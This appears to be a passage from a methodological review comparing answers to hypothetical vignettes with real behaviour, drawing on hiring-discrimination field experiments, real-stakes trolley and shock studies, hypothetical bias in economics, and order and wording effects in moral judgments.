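Forster and Neugebauer studied whether employers would invite young apprenticeship applicants to an interview or an assessment test. They sent fictitious applications to 3,002 German employers who had advertised apprenticeships in electronics, laboratory work, administration or media. Each employer received one application, with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. The researchers randomly varied whether the applicant had a German name, such as Julia Fischer, or a Turkish one, such as Zeynep Yilmaz, and whether the applicant had applied straight from school or after dropping out of college.

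Eight weeks later, the researchers invited the same employers to an online survey about fictitious applicants, without revealing the earlier experiment. The 480 employers who completed it each saw eight profiles with shortened versions of the same documents. They rated every applicant and then chose whom to invite from a page listing all eight. Recruiters had told the researchers beforehand that they worked in roughly this way.

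A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7.0 percentage points in the field experiment and by 0.1 points in the survey. The survey estimate has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a penalty near 7 points would have been clearly visible.

The survey and field results differed on education, where they were expected to agree because employers have no reason to be embarrassed about preferring one educational path to another. In the field, applicants who had dropped out of college did 2.8 points better than those who had never gone to college, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the survey, they did 5.0 points worse, which was significant. The gap between the two results was also significant.

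Employers invited similar shares of applicants overall, 54 percent in the field and 59 percent in the survey. This is the reverse of the Swiss result, where the best survey reproduced the effects but not the overall rate. Some of the agreement in rates is probably luck, because a quarter of the survey profiles had a lower school certificate that none of the field applicants had.

Forster and Neugebauer then looked for respondents whose answers might be more trustworthy. They used a six-item questionnaire to measure social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. They measured effort by the time spent on each profile and by a questionnaire about attitudes to surveys. After dividing the respondents into thirds on each measure, they found no group with a significant penalty for Turkish names. The two questionnaires sort people only roughly, with internal consistency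 of about 0.65 out of a possible 1. But the survey also came no closer to the field results when the researchers used only the first profile each employer saw, only recruiters who made the decision alone, or only those who considered the profiles realistic.

### Was the comparison fair?

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two German experiments differed too much to show that the survey method was at fault. All the field applicants had average grades and parents of middling social status, whereas both varied widely in the survey. People tend to give an attribute more weight when it has more levels or more extreme ones, so the large differences in grades may have drawn attention away from the names. Only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles, or 8 percent, had a combination of grades, background and education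 that also occurred in the field.

Pickett also objects that the names and photographs differed between the experiments, and that employers in the survey knew the researchers could identify them. Many of these employers had recently invited an applicant who then turned them down or never replied, which could have affected how they judged similar applicants.

In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) argue that a survey and a field experiment can never be identical. Survey respondents always know they are being surveyed, and sending the same profiles twice would have revealed the first experiment. In the field, the fictitious applicants also competed with real ones, whom researchers cannot control. When Forster and Neugebauer adjusted the survey results for the particular names and photographs used, the effects of ethnicity and education barely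 changed.

Pickett is right that the study cannot isolate the effect of a decision being hypothetical, because too many other things changed with it. But a researcher who had run only this survey would have wrongly concluded that German employers do not discriminate against applicants with Turkish names. The survey was also much more realistic than usual. Forster and Neugebauer's example of a typical vignette is two sentences about a male applicant with a Turkish name, an upper-secondary certificate and average grades. Most of the differences Pickett lists would be at least as large in a study using such vignettes. However, results for two attributes in one country's apprenticeship market are weak evidence for the original article's conclusion that factorial surveys "are not suited for studying hiring behavior".

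### Other comparisons in hiring

The best-known comparison of this kind took place in Milwaukee, where the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs at 350 employers. One man in each pair presented a criminal record. In a later survey, interviewers described to the employers a similar applicant named Chad, who was 23, had good references and had finished a prison sentence for a drug offence a month earlier. Pager and Quillian compared the two sets of results in 2005. As Brauer, Day and Hammond recount in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, 62 percent of the employers said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad. In the field, white applicants with a record had received callbacks from 17 percent of employers, and black applicants with a record from 5 percent.

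The gap in overall rates is large, but the two situations differed somewhat. Chad had no competitors in the vignette, while every employer in the field study also heard from an equally qualified man without a record. Pickett adds that a telephone interview is a poor way to present a vignette, because people struggle to remember a paragraph read aloud to them.

Pager and Quillian's other, better-known result is that employers who said they were willing to hire Chad were no more likely than the rest to have called back an applicant with a record. With only 11 callbacks from 156 employers, the data are far too limited to prove that what employers say has nothing to do with what they do, though other scholars often cite the result as proof of this. Brauer and colleagues calculate that a study like this would have had a 22 to 66 percent chance of detecting even a strong association, depending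 on how one groups the employers' answers. With the original grouping, they estimate no difference in callback rates between willing and unwilling employers, but their 95 percent interval runs from 9 points lower to 8 points higher, and they count a difference of 8 points as a strong association.

This result also concerns whether the individuals who say yes are the ones who later act, rather than attribute effects or overall rates. A survey could be wrong about which individuals will act and still be right about which applicants employers prefer on average.

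Wulff and Villadsen (2019), in *Are Survey Experiments as Valid as Field Experiments in Management Research?*, ran one field experiment and two surveys on ethnic discrimination in recruitment. The field experiment showed discrimination against immigrants. One survey showed no difference between native and immigrant candidates, and the other showed a preference for immigrants. Because the two surveys also disagreed with each other, researchers could not correct both by adjusting for a fixed amount of understated discrimination.

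Researchers are still comparing vignette answers with real decisions. *Behavioral Validity in Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025), for example, combines a factorial survey and a field experiment on the recruitment of disadvantaged groups.

### What might explain the disagreement

The Zurich university results show that the sample matters, but surveying the right people is not enough to make vignette answers match real decisions. Forster and Neugebauer surveyed the employers who had received their applications, and the survey and field results still differed when they restricted the field data to employers who had also answered the survey.

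Differences in information offer a better explanation. The Swiss respondents saw the same kinds of facts as voters saw in the leaflet, and the Mannheim students saw the actual email. The German employers saw a shortened application and a different set of competitors. Complete information does not guarantee that vignette answers will match real decisions, since the Swiss single vignette also included everything in the leaflet. But missing information can make the match worse, as a survey of 1,897 villagers in three Chinese provinces illustrates.

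Interviewers told the villagers about Mr Wang, who returns from working elsewhere to find that the village has given his land to Mr Chen. More than a third said they would go to court in Mr Wang's place. Among villagers who had been in a real dispute of this kind, 10 percent had tried to. The interviewers also asked about reasons for not acting. In real disputes, 27 percent said the other side was too powerful, compared with 3 percent in the hypothetical one. The story gives no information about Mr Chen's power, and few villagers seem to have considered it. In line with this, people with relatives in government were more likely to have acted in real disputes, but no more likely to say they would act in Mr Wang's place. The researchers did not assign these family ties at random, so the comparison is less secure than the Swiss or German ones.

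These results only partly fit many researchers' suspicion that surveys fail mainly on sensitive topics, where people hide what they think. Hiding could well be why the penalty for Turkish names disappeared in Germany, but it cannot explain why the education effect failed as well. It also doesn't fit the Swiss results, because discrimination by origin is sensitive in Switzerland too, and respondents in the paired designs showed it openly. Employers sometimes show such preferences as well. *Employer Preferences Towards Recruitment of Refugees* (Ravn and Bredgaard, 2021) describes a factorial survey in which Swiss human resource managers rated applicants with Turkish or Polish parents below Swiss and Spanish ones. Without a record of those managers' real decisions, nobody can tell whether the survey captured the full size of the penalty.

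Petzold and Wolbring argue that vignettes predict behavior poorly when the topic is sensitive and the respectable choice involves effort or risk in real life but not in a survey. Replying to a misdirected email takes a minute, so people who think they should do it often will. An employer may see hiring someone with a criminal record as risky, but can tell an interviewer they would do it without taking that risk. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, apply this idea to 16 validation studies. When the behavior involved little effort or risk, or social norms were weak, vignettes often identified the attributes that mattered but overstated how often people would act. When the effort or risk was high and norms were strong, as in hiring discrimination and companies' compliance with regulations, vignettes misjudged both the effects of the attributes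 and how often people acted.

This is the most useful guide available, and the Chinese survey fits it, since going to court is costly and villagers greatly overestimated how often they would do it. It explains the German results less well. Interviews take time whoever the applicant is, which should mainly have led employers to invite fewer people than they said they would, but the two rates were only 5 points apart. Cost could explain the missing penalty only if employers regarded applicants with Turkish names as more expensive or risky to take on. Some may, but Forster and Neugebauer did not measure this.

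Researchers can also too easily choose a study's category after seeing its result. Petzold and Wolbring put the Swiss referendums among the decisions that involve few social norms, but Hainmueller and colleagues considered them an especially hard test because they expected strong pressure to give the acceptable answer. If the paired conjoint had failed, researchers could just as easily have called the topic highly sensitive and counted the failure as support for the theory. A proper test would need to vary how much people give up in a single real decision while keeping the topic, the people and the information the same, which is easier in a laboratory.

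## Laboratory experiments with real harm or money at stake

In a laboratory, researchers can put the same decision to two groups and make it real for only one of them. This should remove the differences in applicants, competitors and information that complicated the hiring studies. The best-known experiment of this kind still left some large differences between the groups.

### Paying to spare someone pain

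FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and let them spend it on protecting a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 stopped the shock, paying nothing allowed the strongest shock, and paying something in between weakened it. The participants had met the stranger and felt a weak sample shock themselves. After each choice, they watched the stranger's hand react on what they believed was live video. It was a recording, and the stranger worked for the researchers. At the end, the computer multiplied the remaining money by a random number up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could leave with £200.

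Another 26 people read a short description of this situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. People in the real version kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent had predicted that people would keep less when the shocks and money were real.

These two averages come from different questions. People in the real version made 20 graded choices, but the written version asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The published figures are consistent with all-or-nothing answers. If two of the 26 people kept the full £20 and the other 24 kept nothing, the average is £1.54 and the standard deviation is £5.43, which matches the reported results to within a penny. Someone who would have paid £8 and kept £12 could not say so and might well have chosen to pay the full £20.

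The groups also arrived with different expectations. The researchers recruited the real group for a study of economic decisions, while people given the written version imagined a psychology experiment about shocks. FeldmanHall and colleagues acknowledge this difference but think it is too small to explain the gap in results. Disbelief is a less likely explanation, because the researchers excluded four people who doubted the set-up, and the 15 who believed in it most firmly still kept £11.75.

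A second study added three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real one:

| Version | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | 26 | Read a short description and answered one question |
| Enriched scenario | 63 | Read a longer description |
| Trial by trial | 18 | Worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, with imaginary money and shocks |
| Near-real | 15 | Also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but the money and shocks were still imaginary |
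| Real | 20 | Did the same for real money, believing that the shocks were real |

The amount people kept rose at each step, and the near-real group kept about as much as the real group. The comparison is imprecise because the groups had only 15 and 20 people. If answers varied as much in the near-real group as in the real one, the study could have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction. Even a difference of that size would mean that most of the £11 gap had closed.

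This result undermines one of the paper's explanations. FeldmanHall and colleagues attribute the first gap to the lure of real money, but the near-real group had no real money at stake and kept just as much. Something else in the procedure must have influenced them, and each step changed several things at once. Working through the rounds let people give up part of the money. They also learned from the sample shock how bad the weakest one was, and people in the real version rated it only 3.25 out of 10 for pain. Readers of the written scenario knew only that the shocks were painful but harmless. Part of the hypothetical gap may therefore come from missing information, as with the Chinese villagers who did not know how powerful Mr Chen was.

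### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) removed personal gain from the decision by recreating Foot's tram case with mice. One at a time, 192 students at Ghent University entered a room where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

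Of the students who faced real mice, 16 percent did not press the button, compared with 34 percent of those who imagined the mice. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 7 to 29 percentage points. The 83 students who imagined the mice were the rest of the same pool, and Bostyn and colleagues do not say that they assigned students to the two versions at random. They also lost 16 of the 208 students they had invited to the real version, including one who left on seeing the cages. Even if all 16 would have refused to press the button, the share of refusals would have been about 23 percent, still below the 34 percent in the imagined version.

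It is less clear than in the Cambridge study whether the students believed the shocks were real. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shocks would follow, they answered 55 percent on average. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because by then the timer had run out and an experimenter was debriefing them. Most also said the decision had made them very uncomfortable, and the results barely changed when the researchers excluded the 12 students who said they had been certain that no shocks would follow.

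The study's more controversial result is that students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not reliably predict what they did when the mice were real. One or two weeks before the mouse task, the students had rated ten written dilemmas in which someone could harm one person to save several. Philosophers call a preference for the better outcome consequentialist or utilitarian, and a refusal to do the harm deontological. Among students who only imagined the mice, each extra point of consequentialism on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14, which would raise the chance of pressing from the group's average of 66 percent to about 81 percent. Among those who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which would raise the chance from 84 to about 88 percent, but this effect was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical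 dilemmas has little predictive value for behaviour.

One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two associations differ. Critics reanalysed the data with a direct test of the difference and found none. The published numbers give a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-choice odds ratio, so the true association with real behaviour could be zero or as strong as the association with imagined behaviour.

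In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept the test but call it badly underpowered because the hypothetical group was small. They argue that the real-choice group was large enough on its own, with at least 97 percent power to detect an association as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own result, whose standard error implies power closer to 55 percent.

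The original article also reported a Bayes factor of 5.6 in favour of no association, meaning that the data were 5.6 times as likely if the true association was zero as they were under the range of alternatives that the researchers specified. But within that range, the researchers assigned a probability of about 39 percent to odds ratios above 12 or below one-twelfth. These alternatives are so extreme that almost any modest result would favour no association.

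Plunkett and Greene (2019) agree that studying hypothetical judgments cannot replace studying real decisions, but they dispute the finding of no association between the two. They subtracted each student's rating of the deontological option from their rating of the consequentialist one, and found a marginally significant association between this score and the real choice. Bostyn and Roets object that the two ratings measure separate things and have different variances, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

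Plunkett and Greene also argue that tram dilemmas are meant to reveal which features of a situation change people's judgments, such as whether the harm comes from a switch or a push. In a factorial survey, these are called attribute effects. The mouse experiment measured the gap in overall rates and how well answers predict individual choices, but it could not test any attribute effect because it used a single situation.

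### Children's meals

If making a dilemma real always moved people in the same direction, researchers could simply correct for it. An earlier experiment by Gold, Colman and Pulford shows that it does not. Their participants decided whether to click a switch that would take a meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage to prevent five others from losing theirs. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, set the results against those of the mouse experiment:

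| Who decided | Would act, hypothetical | Acted, real |
|---|---|---|
| British participants, meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, meals | 73% | 49% |
| Belgian students, mice | 66% | 84% |

When the choice was real rather than hypothetical, people were less willing to sacrifice the one for the five with meals but more willing with mice. The difference between the two nationalities on the meals question was 18 percentage points when the choice was hypothetical and 31 in the same direction when it was real.

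Bostyn and Roets suggest that taking away a benefit differs from inflicting harm. Whatever participants in the meals study decided, the orphanage received more meals than it would have without the experiment. The children were also on another continent and would feel the effect only weeks later, whereas the mice were in the room. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and the studies also differed in their victims, countries and procedures.

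Colman and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the mouse and Cambridge shock results. Calm people misjudge how they will feel and act in a heated state, a mistake the economist George Loewenstein calls the hot-cold empathy gap. They may also overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. Students who only imagined the mice may therefore have expected pressing the button to feel worse than it did. This explanation fits the meal results less well, because nobody had to watch a child go without a meal.

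Bostyn and colleagues also mentioned that people may answer hypothetical questions partly to display virtue. This explanation is too flexible to be much use here. Both refusing to hurt a mouse and saving five children from hunger can look virtuous, so it could account for a gap in either direction between hypothetical and real choices.

Gold, Colman and Pulford later used the meals task to test an attribute effect. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, and others by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. Significantly more people judged the switch permissible than the dragging, as in ordinary written dilemmas. But Colman and colleagues report no significant difference in how often people took each action, though they warn that this does not prove the difference was zero. They also found that people's judgments of what was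 right were related to what they did, so the judgments gave some information about behaviour even though the attribute effect did not clearly appear in it.

### Human volunteers and other people's pay

In 2018, Bostyn and colleagues ruled out human victims because people who consent to a shock are no longer the involuntary victims that the dilemma requires. They later accepted that compromise and used people who had consented. In the two studies in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants decided whether two people would receive a painful electric shock or a third person would instead. This time the shocks were real. To choose the third person, participants had to walk up, look that person in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

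The participants had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers predicted their real choices. The article describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his account for general readers. Both descriptions are consistent with the mouse data, whose wide interval allowed for a weak or moderate association. Neither how close the participants stood to the people at risk nor the sex of those people significantly affected the choices.

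After watching the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn reports that the first choice did not predict the second, so the two-thirds who repeated their choice may not have been following a principle. Unrelated choices can still produce this switch rate when one option is much more popular. If 80 percent of people choose it each time, regardless of what they chose before, 32 percent will switch.

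A second choice like this lets participants consider whose turn it is to suffer, which readers of a one-off written tram case cannot do because the people on the tracks have no history. Participants also gave reasons that fit neither consequentialism nor deontology. Some thought the pair was better off than the person sitting alone because pain was easier to bear in company. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate because they did not want responsibility for choosing a victim.

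Researchers can run a similar test with money, without deception or pain. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered written tram dilemmas four or five years earlier. They saw pictures of a tram heading for bags of money and could divert it onto a track with a different number of bags. Each bag was another participant's one-dollar bonus. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier survey were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario.

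That is a long time for an answer to stay predictive, but the result is weaker evidence about moral dilemmas than it seems. Some scenarios had bags on only one track, so nobody had to lose anything. When Dickinson counted only the scenarios with bags on both tracks and unequal numbers, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer significant on a conventional two-sided test. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning also made fewer choices that destroyed more bonuses than necessary, so part of the consistency between the surveys may reflect attention rather than moral outlook.

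The links between personality and choice carried over less well to real stakes. Participants with more callous or manipulative traits had made more immoral choices in the earlier hypothetical dilemmas, but they did not do so when real bonuses were at stake. Bostyn and colleagues had found the same pattern in their experiment with mice, where psychopathic traits were associated with consequentialist answers to hypothetical dilemmas but had no detectable connection with pressing the button. A researcher who knew only the hypothetical answers might have concluded that people who sacrifice one to save five tend to lack empathy.

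### Hypothetical payments in economics

Economists study the gap because governments and firms often need to know what people would pay for something that nobody yet sells, such as a cleaner river. Economists call the amount by which hypothetical payments exceed real ones "hypothetical bias."

In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had used the same method to elicit hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay £13.50 for something when real payments were £10. A few studies had much higher ratios. In 2020, Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt combined 77 studies of consumer goods and found that hypothetical payments exceeded real ones by 21 percent on average. They also found that indirect methods, which include conjoint designs, overstated real payments by more than asking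 people for a price did. The conjoint format that came closest to the Swiss votes is therefore not the safest choice for every purpose.

The Cambridge result looks less extraordinary on this scale. People in the written scenario would have spent £18.47 of their £20 to prevent the shocks, and people in the real version spent £7.48, a ratio of about 2.5. The gap looks larger when measured by the money people kept, which was eight times as much when the choice was real.

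One remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the money were real. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found in 1999 that a long script eliminated this overstatement in their experiments, but later results have been mixed. John List found that a script worked for ordinary buyers of collectible sports cards but not for experienced card dealers. The warning may also lower answers by suggestion, and researchers cannot tell whether it has lowered them by the right amount without a record of real payments.

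The other approach is to give the answers consequences. Richard Carson, Theodore Groves and List (2014) had people vote on whether to pay for something, and varied the chance that the vote would be binding. As long as there was some chance, people voted much as they did when the vote was certain to be binding. Respondents who believe a survey will influence a real decision have a reason to answer carefully. A developer who will use the answers to shape an AI assistant can truthfully tell respondents that their answers will affect it.

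### Do words or deeds show a person's values?

When people say they would pay one amount but actually pay another, economists treat the actual payment as correct and the difference as error. That is right for forecasting sales, but someone who wants to know what people value has to decide whether to accept the same assumption.

The first argument for studying real choices is that people can say they would give up £20 to protect a stranger without losing any money. Their answers therefore give little idea of how much the stranger's pain matters to them compared with the money, whereas a real choice makes them weigh the two. People are also poor at predicting what they and others will do, as the failed predictions in the Cambridge survey suggest. And a real situation can remind people of considerations they sincerely hold but forget when reading a short text. Wanting to share pain equally is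 a moral view, and many of Bostyn's participants acted on it only after they had watched somebody suffer.

The argument against inferring values from behaviour is that people often do things they think are wrong. Someone who keeps £12 while a stranger receives shocks may act from greed and be ashamed an hour later. Other pressures can also lead people to act against their values. The students in the mouse experiment, for example, had 20 seconds to decide, with an experimenter in the room. According to Colman and colleagues, what people consider permissible is only one influence on what they do. If that is right, researchers who treat behaviour as the measure of values would record moments of weakness as things people believe are right.

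The mouse experiment offers some support for this view. Students whose earlier answers were more consequentialist felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision, whether or not those answers predicted the decision itself. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with 0.7 points less discomfort on a seven-point scale. Since most students pressed the button, one would expect this result if the written answers reflected values that the situation sometimes overrode. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that some people are less troubled by dilemmas of any kind. Bostyn and Roets agree that hypothetical answers are worth studying even when they do not predict behaviour, partly because they help explain how people judge one another.

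Temptation cannot explain all the gaps, though. Nobody gained anything by pressing the button, and the near-real group in Cambridge had only imaginary money to keep. The near-real group may have correctly predicted that they would give in to temptation. Or the sample shock may have persuaded them that keeping some of the money was acceptable, which would make their answers better-informed judgments rather than predictions of weakness.

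To help separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people in both the written and near-real versions how much a person *should* pay, as well as how much they would pay themselves. If feeling the shock lowered both amounts, it would have changed people's moral judgment. If it lowered only the amount they would pay, temptation would be the better explanation. Researchers could also let participants commit to paying before the session, since people who regard their later choice as a lapse have a reason to prevent it. A week later, with the facts still fresh but no money at stake, researchers could ask participants whether they stand by what they did.

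The answer affects how a developer should use behaviour in the disclosure example. Suppose most office workers say an assistant should not tell the manager that Daniel is ill, but tell the manager themselves when asked. If they do so because the manager decides their pay, their behaviour is a poor guide for an assistant that has no pay to lose. If they do so because Daniel's empty desk reminded them that six people had been sharing his office, the developer should add those people to the scenario and ask again.

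## Experiments on order, wording and answer format

Respondents' answers should change when they learn about the six people in Daniel's office, because that is a new fact. But answers to vignettes also change when the facts stay the same and only the presentation differs. Presentation affects judgments about what is right as well as predictions of behaviour, so it matters even to a developer who only wants the judgments.

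An earlier scenario can influence the answer to a later one. In 1996, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron asked people about Nick, who lies about a likely defect in order to sell his car to Kathy. Kathy is a friend in one version and a stranger in the other. Demaree-Cotton (2014) recounts in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that 88 percent of people who read the stranger version first rated the lie worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66 percent of those who read the friend version first.

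The position of an attribute within a vignette may also matter. Respondents might give Daniel's consent more weight if it comes in the first line than in the last.

The order of the answer options can have a similar effect. If people are asked whether the assistant should tell, refuse or check with Daniel, some may favour whichever option they see first. *First equals most important?* (Auspurg and Jäckle, 2012) reviews research suggesting that people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, although many experiments find neither pattern.

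People answering a long series of vignettes get quicker and more consistent with practice, but later they tire, so the twentieth vignette may get less thought than the fifth.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The best-known experiments on scenario order use two versions of Foot's tram case, with a runaway boxcar in place of the tram. In Switch, as in Foot's original, someone can divert the boxcar from five people towards one. In Push, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Testing professional philosophers is a demanding test of order effects because most already know these cases and have had time to form an opinion.

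Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. The table shows how many in each group rated the two actions as morally equivalent:

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| 91 philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

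The order of the cases even seemed to influence which principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers who read Switch-type cases first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who read Push-type cases first.

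The same researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim in front of the boxcar.

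Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 percent of the time when Switch came first and 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 percent. Most of the change was in the ratings of Switch. On average, participants rated it slightly good (3.2) when it came first and slightly bad (4.2) when they had already read about a worse action.

Half of the participants also had to reflect before answering. The instructions asked them to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and they could not answer for 15 seconds. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants. They were less likely to rate the two cases equally (39 percent against 54), but the researchers found no evidence that order influenced them less. The researchers also did not find a smaller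 order effect among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them.

These results show that expertise does not make people immune to order effects, but they do not establish that philosophers are as easily swayed as everyone else. The published percentages imply that order changed the share of equal ratings by roughly 14 points among philosophers and 27 among other academics, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study had a 95 percent chance of detecting such a difference only if the odds ratio for the order effect was about 2.3 times as large in one group as in the other, so it could have missed a substantial benefit of expertise or of pausing. In 2012, however, philosophers' answers shifted slightly more than the others' did. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on Daily Nous by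 researchers in this field, says that other studies have since confirmed the order effect among philosophers.

The finding about principles has held up less well. In 2015, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62 percent did after reading Push or Drop first. The difference was small, non-significant, and in the opposite direction from the original finding.

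### Wording

The 2015 experiment also tested wording. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers whose first scenario was worded in terms of deaths, 79 percent chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent of those whose first scenario was worded in terms of lives saved. For other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. These figures combine responses to this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident.

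Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) had found a strong effect of the same kind in moral dilemmas when they described identical outcomes in terms of either killing or saving (*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*).

Some of this effect may be a reasonable response to ambiguous language. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" can mean that at least 600 will, which would make the gamble more attractive in the version about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have influenced answers to the second scenario people saw just as much. Instead, those answers moved towards the answers people gave when they read the other wording first. This is good evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation.

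Wording effects this large are unusual. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average difference of 0.50 standard deviations between positive and negative wordings. The difference fell to 0.22 after correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, these figures correspond to shifts of roughly 20 and 9 percentage points.

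Changing the wording of a question may change what it means. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, had people judge 15 vignettes using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Someone can consistently think that Maria was wrong to hide the death from her father but does not deserve blame. If two surveys use different words, their results may differ because the questions mean different things rather than because of a bias.

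### Why the effect mostly runs one way

People judge the action in Switch much more harshly after reading Push, but reading Switch first does little to improve their view of Push. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) describes this pattern in earlier work. In one 2008 experiment, 94 percent of people accepted the action in Switch when it came first and 78 percent when it followed Push. Acceptance of Push was 46 or 48 percent, depending on the order. Petrinovich and O'Neill had tested whether order changed the whole pattern of answers, and reported an effect in only one of their three series of dilemmas. When Wiegmann and colleagues reanalysed individual cases, they found an effect in all three.

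They then ran their own experiment with 50 people. In each of five cases, Karl, who works in a rail control centre, can save three workers from a runaway train, but doing so kills one stranger. Half of the participants began with Push and moved through increasingly acceptable cases to Switch, and the other half saw the cases in reverse order. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last, while Push averaged 2.16 in both positions.

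The individual answers show that this happened because people tended to carry disapproval, but not approval, from case to case. Of the 25 people who began with Push, 20 thought Karl should not act, and only three of those changed their minds by the time they reached Switch. Of the 17 who began with Switch and approved of acting, 11 had turned against it by the time they reached Push.

One possible explanation is that people feel they need a reason to forbid something but not to allow it. Someone who rejects Push may think, "You must not kill an innocent person," and then notice that the same rule forbids the action in Switch. Someone who accepts Switch may never think of a rule. Another possible explanation is that Push provokes a strong emotional reaction that keeps the judgment steady, whereas Switch does not. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

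Order probably has some effect on judgments of Push. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger 2015 sample, people judged it slightly less harshly when it came second (5.2 instead of 5.5), and Drop moved from 4.8 to 4.3. With 25 people per group, Wiegmann and colleagues could easily have missed changes of that size.

They also suspect that their effect on Switch was unusually large because each case differed only slightly from the one before, which made it hard to see where the rule against killing should stop applying. Nobody has confirmed this by varying how similar the cases are within one experiment. If they are right, scenarios that a language model writes from a single seed are especially prone to carry-over when one respondent judges several in a row.

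### Where an attribute stands in the vignette

To test whether an attribute's position affects judgments, Auspurg and Jäckle asked roughly 300 social science students in Germany whether invented employees earned too much or too little. Each student judged 20 employees, described in tables with either eight or twelve attributes. They used two attribute orders and also asked half of the students what a fair income would be.

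With twelve attributes, the order significantly changed the results. Long service with a firm made students more likely to consider someone overpaid in one order and underpaid in the other. Work experience was the fifth most important attribute in one order and the eleventh in the other. With eight attributes, order had no significant effect overall, but it had a barely significant one (p = 0.049) among students who also had to answer the second question.

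Auspurg and Jäckle illustrate the practical consequences of order with the pay gap between men and women that students seemed to consider fair, which was €341 a month in one order and €35 in the other. However, the effect of gender was not significant in either version and did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.32). The results for length of service and experience are better evidence that the order matters.

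The significant changes in weight all involved attributes in the middle of the table, although the researchers had expected those at the top to gain weight. A designer therefore can't correct for position by assuming that respondents give too much weight to the first attribute.

The published version of the study, *First equals most important?* (2017), concludes that strong order effects occur only when vignettes reach a certain complexity or respondents are unsure of their attitudes. A later survey supports the idea that order effects are avoidable. In it, 787 people randomly sampled from register data rated vignettes written as ordinary text, with the attributes in one of four orders. The 3,119 ratings gave no strong evidence of order effects, though people who answered quickly were slightly more influenced by the last attribute.

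### How many vignettes people can judge

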